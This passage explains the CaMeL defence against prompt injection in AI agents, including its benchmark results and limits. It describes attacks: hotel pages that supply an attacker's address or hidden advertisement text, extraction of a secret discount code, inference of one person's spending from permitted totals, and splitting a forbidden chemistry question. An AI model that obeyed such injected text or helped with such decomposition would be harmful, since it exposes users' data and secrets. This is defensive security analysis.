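Changing a value can still do harm. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the design, explains that an attacker may be able to corrupt the data in a tool call that the planner chose correctly. If the customer asks the assistant to send her booking to the email address on the hotel's page, the page could supply an attacker's address. The labels are meant to prevent this. The policy denies the call if they show that the address came from an untrusted page and that its owner isn't among the booking's permitted readers.

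An instruction hierarchy relies on the model to give the hotel's order no authority, whereas CaMeL enforces this in code. Rewording the order can't add a step to the plan, so the adaptive searches that defeated other defences wouldn't work in the same way against CaMeL.

### CaMeL's results and its cost

Nasr and colleagues defeated several other defences on AgentDojo. On the same benchmark, CaMeL eliminated nearly all the prompt injections with comparable performance on the tasks, according to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025). *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes CaMeL as substantially more secure than Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and a defence that restricts which tools an agent can use, with a comparatively modest loss of usefulness. The paper says this loss should shrink as models get better at writing plans.

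The guarantee is narrower than complete protection against injection. The code prevents untrusted text from adding steps to the plan, but it doesn't ensure that the values the text supplies are true. The hotel's page can still give a false check-in time. If a customer asks for a summary of the page, hidden text can make the quarantined model return an advertisement instead. The protection also depends on correct policies. If a policy lets any address receive a booking, the interpreter won't block one sent to an attacker.

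Some of CaMeL's limitations come from having to plan in advance. If a customer asks the assistant to do whatever an airline's email requires, untrusted text would determine the next step, which CaMeL prevents. The company could let such emails trigger only a few approved actions, but the assistant would then be less flexible. Strict policies can also block legitimate requests, such as sending a booking to a relative's new address.

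CaMeL checks its policies when the program calls a tool, so a denial could stop a task partway, for example after the assistant has cancelled one flight but before it has booked another. *CaMeLoT* proposes verifying plans before they run.

### When the user is the one asking

CaMeL trusts the user's request, which makes sense when a hotel is trying to deceive a customer through its web page. When the customer is the attacker, the privileged model writes its plan directly from the attacker's words, and there is no hostile web page to isolate.

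CaMeL can still protect the discount code if the company stores it as a value that only staff may read. The interpreter could then refuse to show a customer the code or an answer computed from it, such as whether any digit repeats. This would stop both a single demand and a series of questions. But if the company leaves the code in the privileged model's prompt, the model could write a fact about the code into the plan with no label showing that it came from a secret.

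Labels also don't help when the user is allowed to read every answer. For example, a corporate travel manager might be allowed to ask for the total spending of any group of at least five employees, but not for one person's spending. She can work out one person's spending by subtracting one permitted total from another, as with Dodd's salary in the college database. Both totals carry labels that let her read them, and she does the subtraction outside the system.

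The same problem arises with dangerous knowledge. A user who splits a forbidden chemistry question into permitted ones isn't injecting commands or sending anyone's data to an outsider. The answers come from the model's training, so no source document lists who may read them.

A CaMeL policy receives the details of one tool call and the labels on its values. To stop the travel manager, it would also need a record of the totals she had already seen and a rule about what they reveal together. Code can enforce such a rule reliably, but someone must first decide which combinations of permitted answers to forbid.
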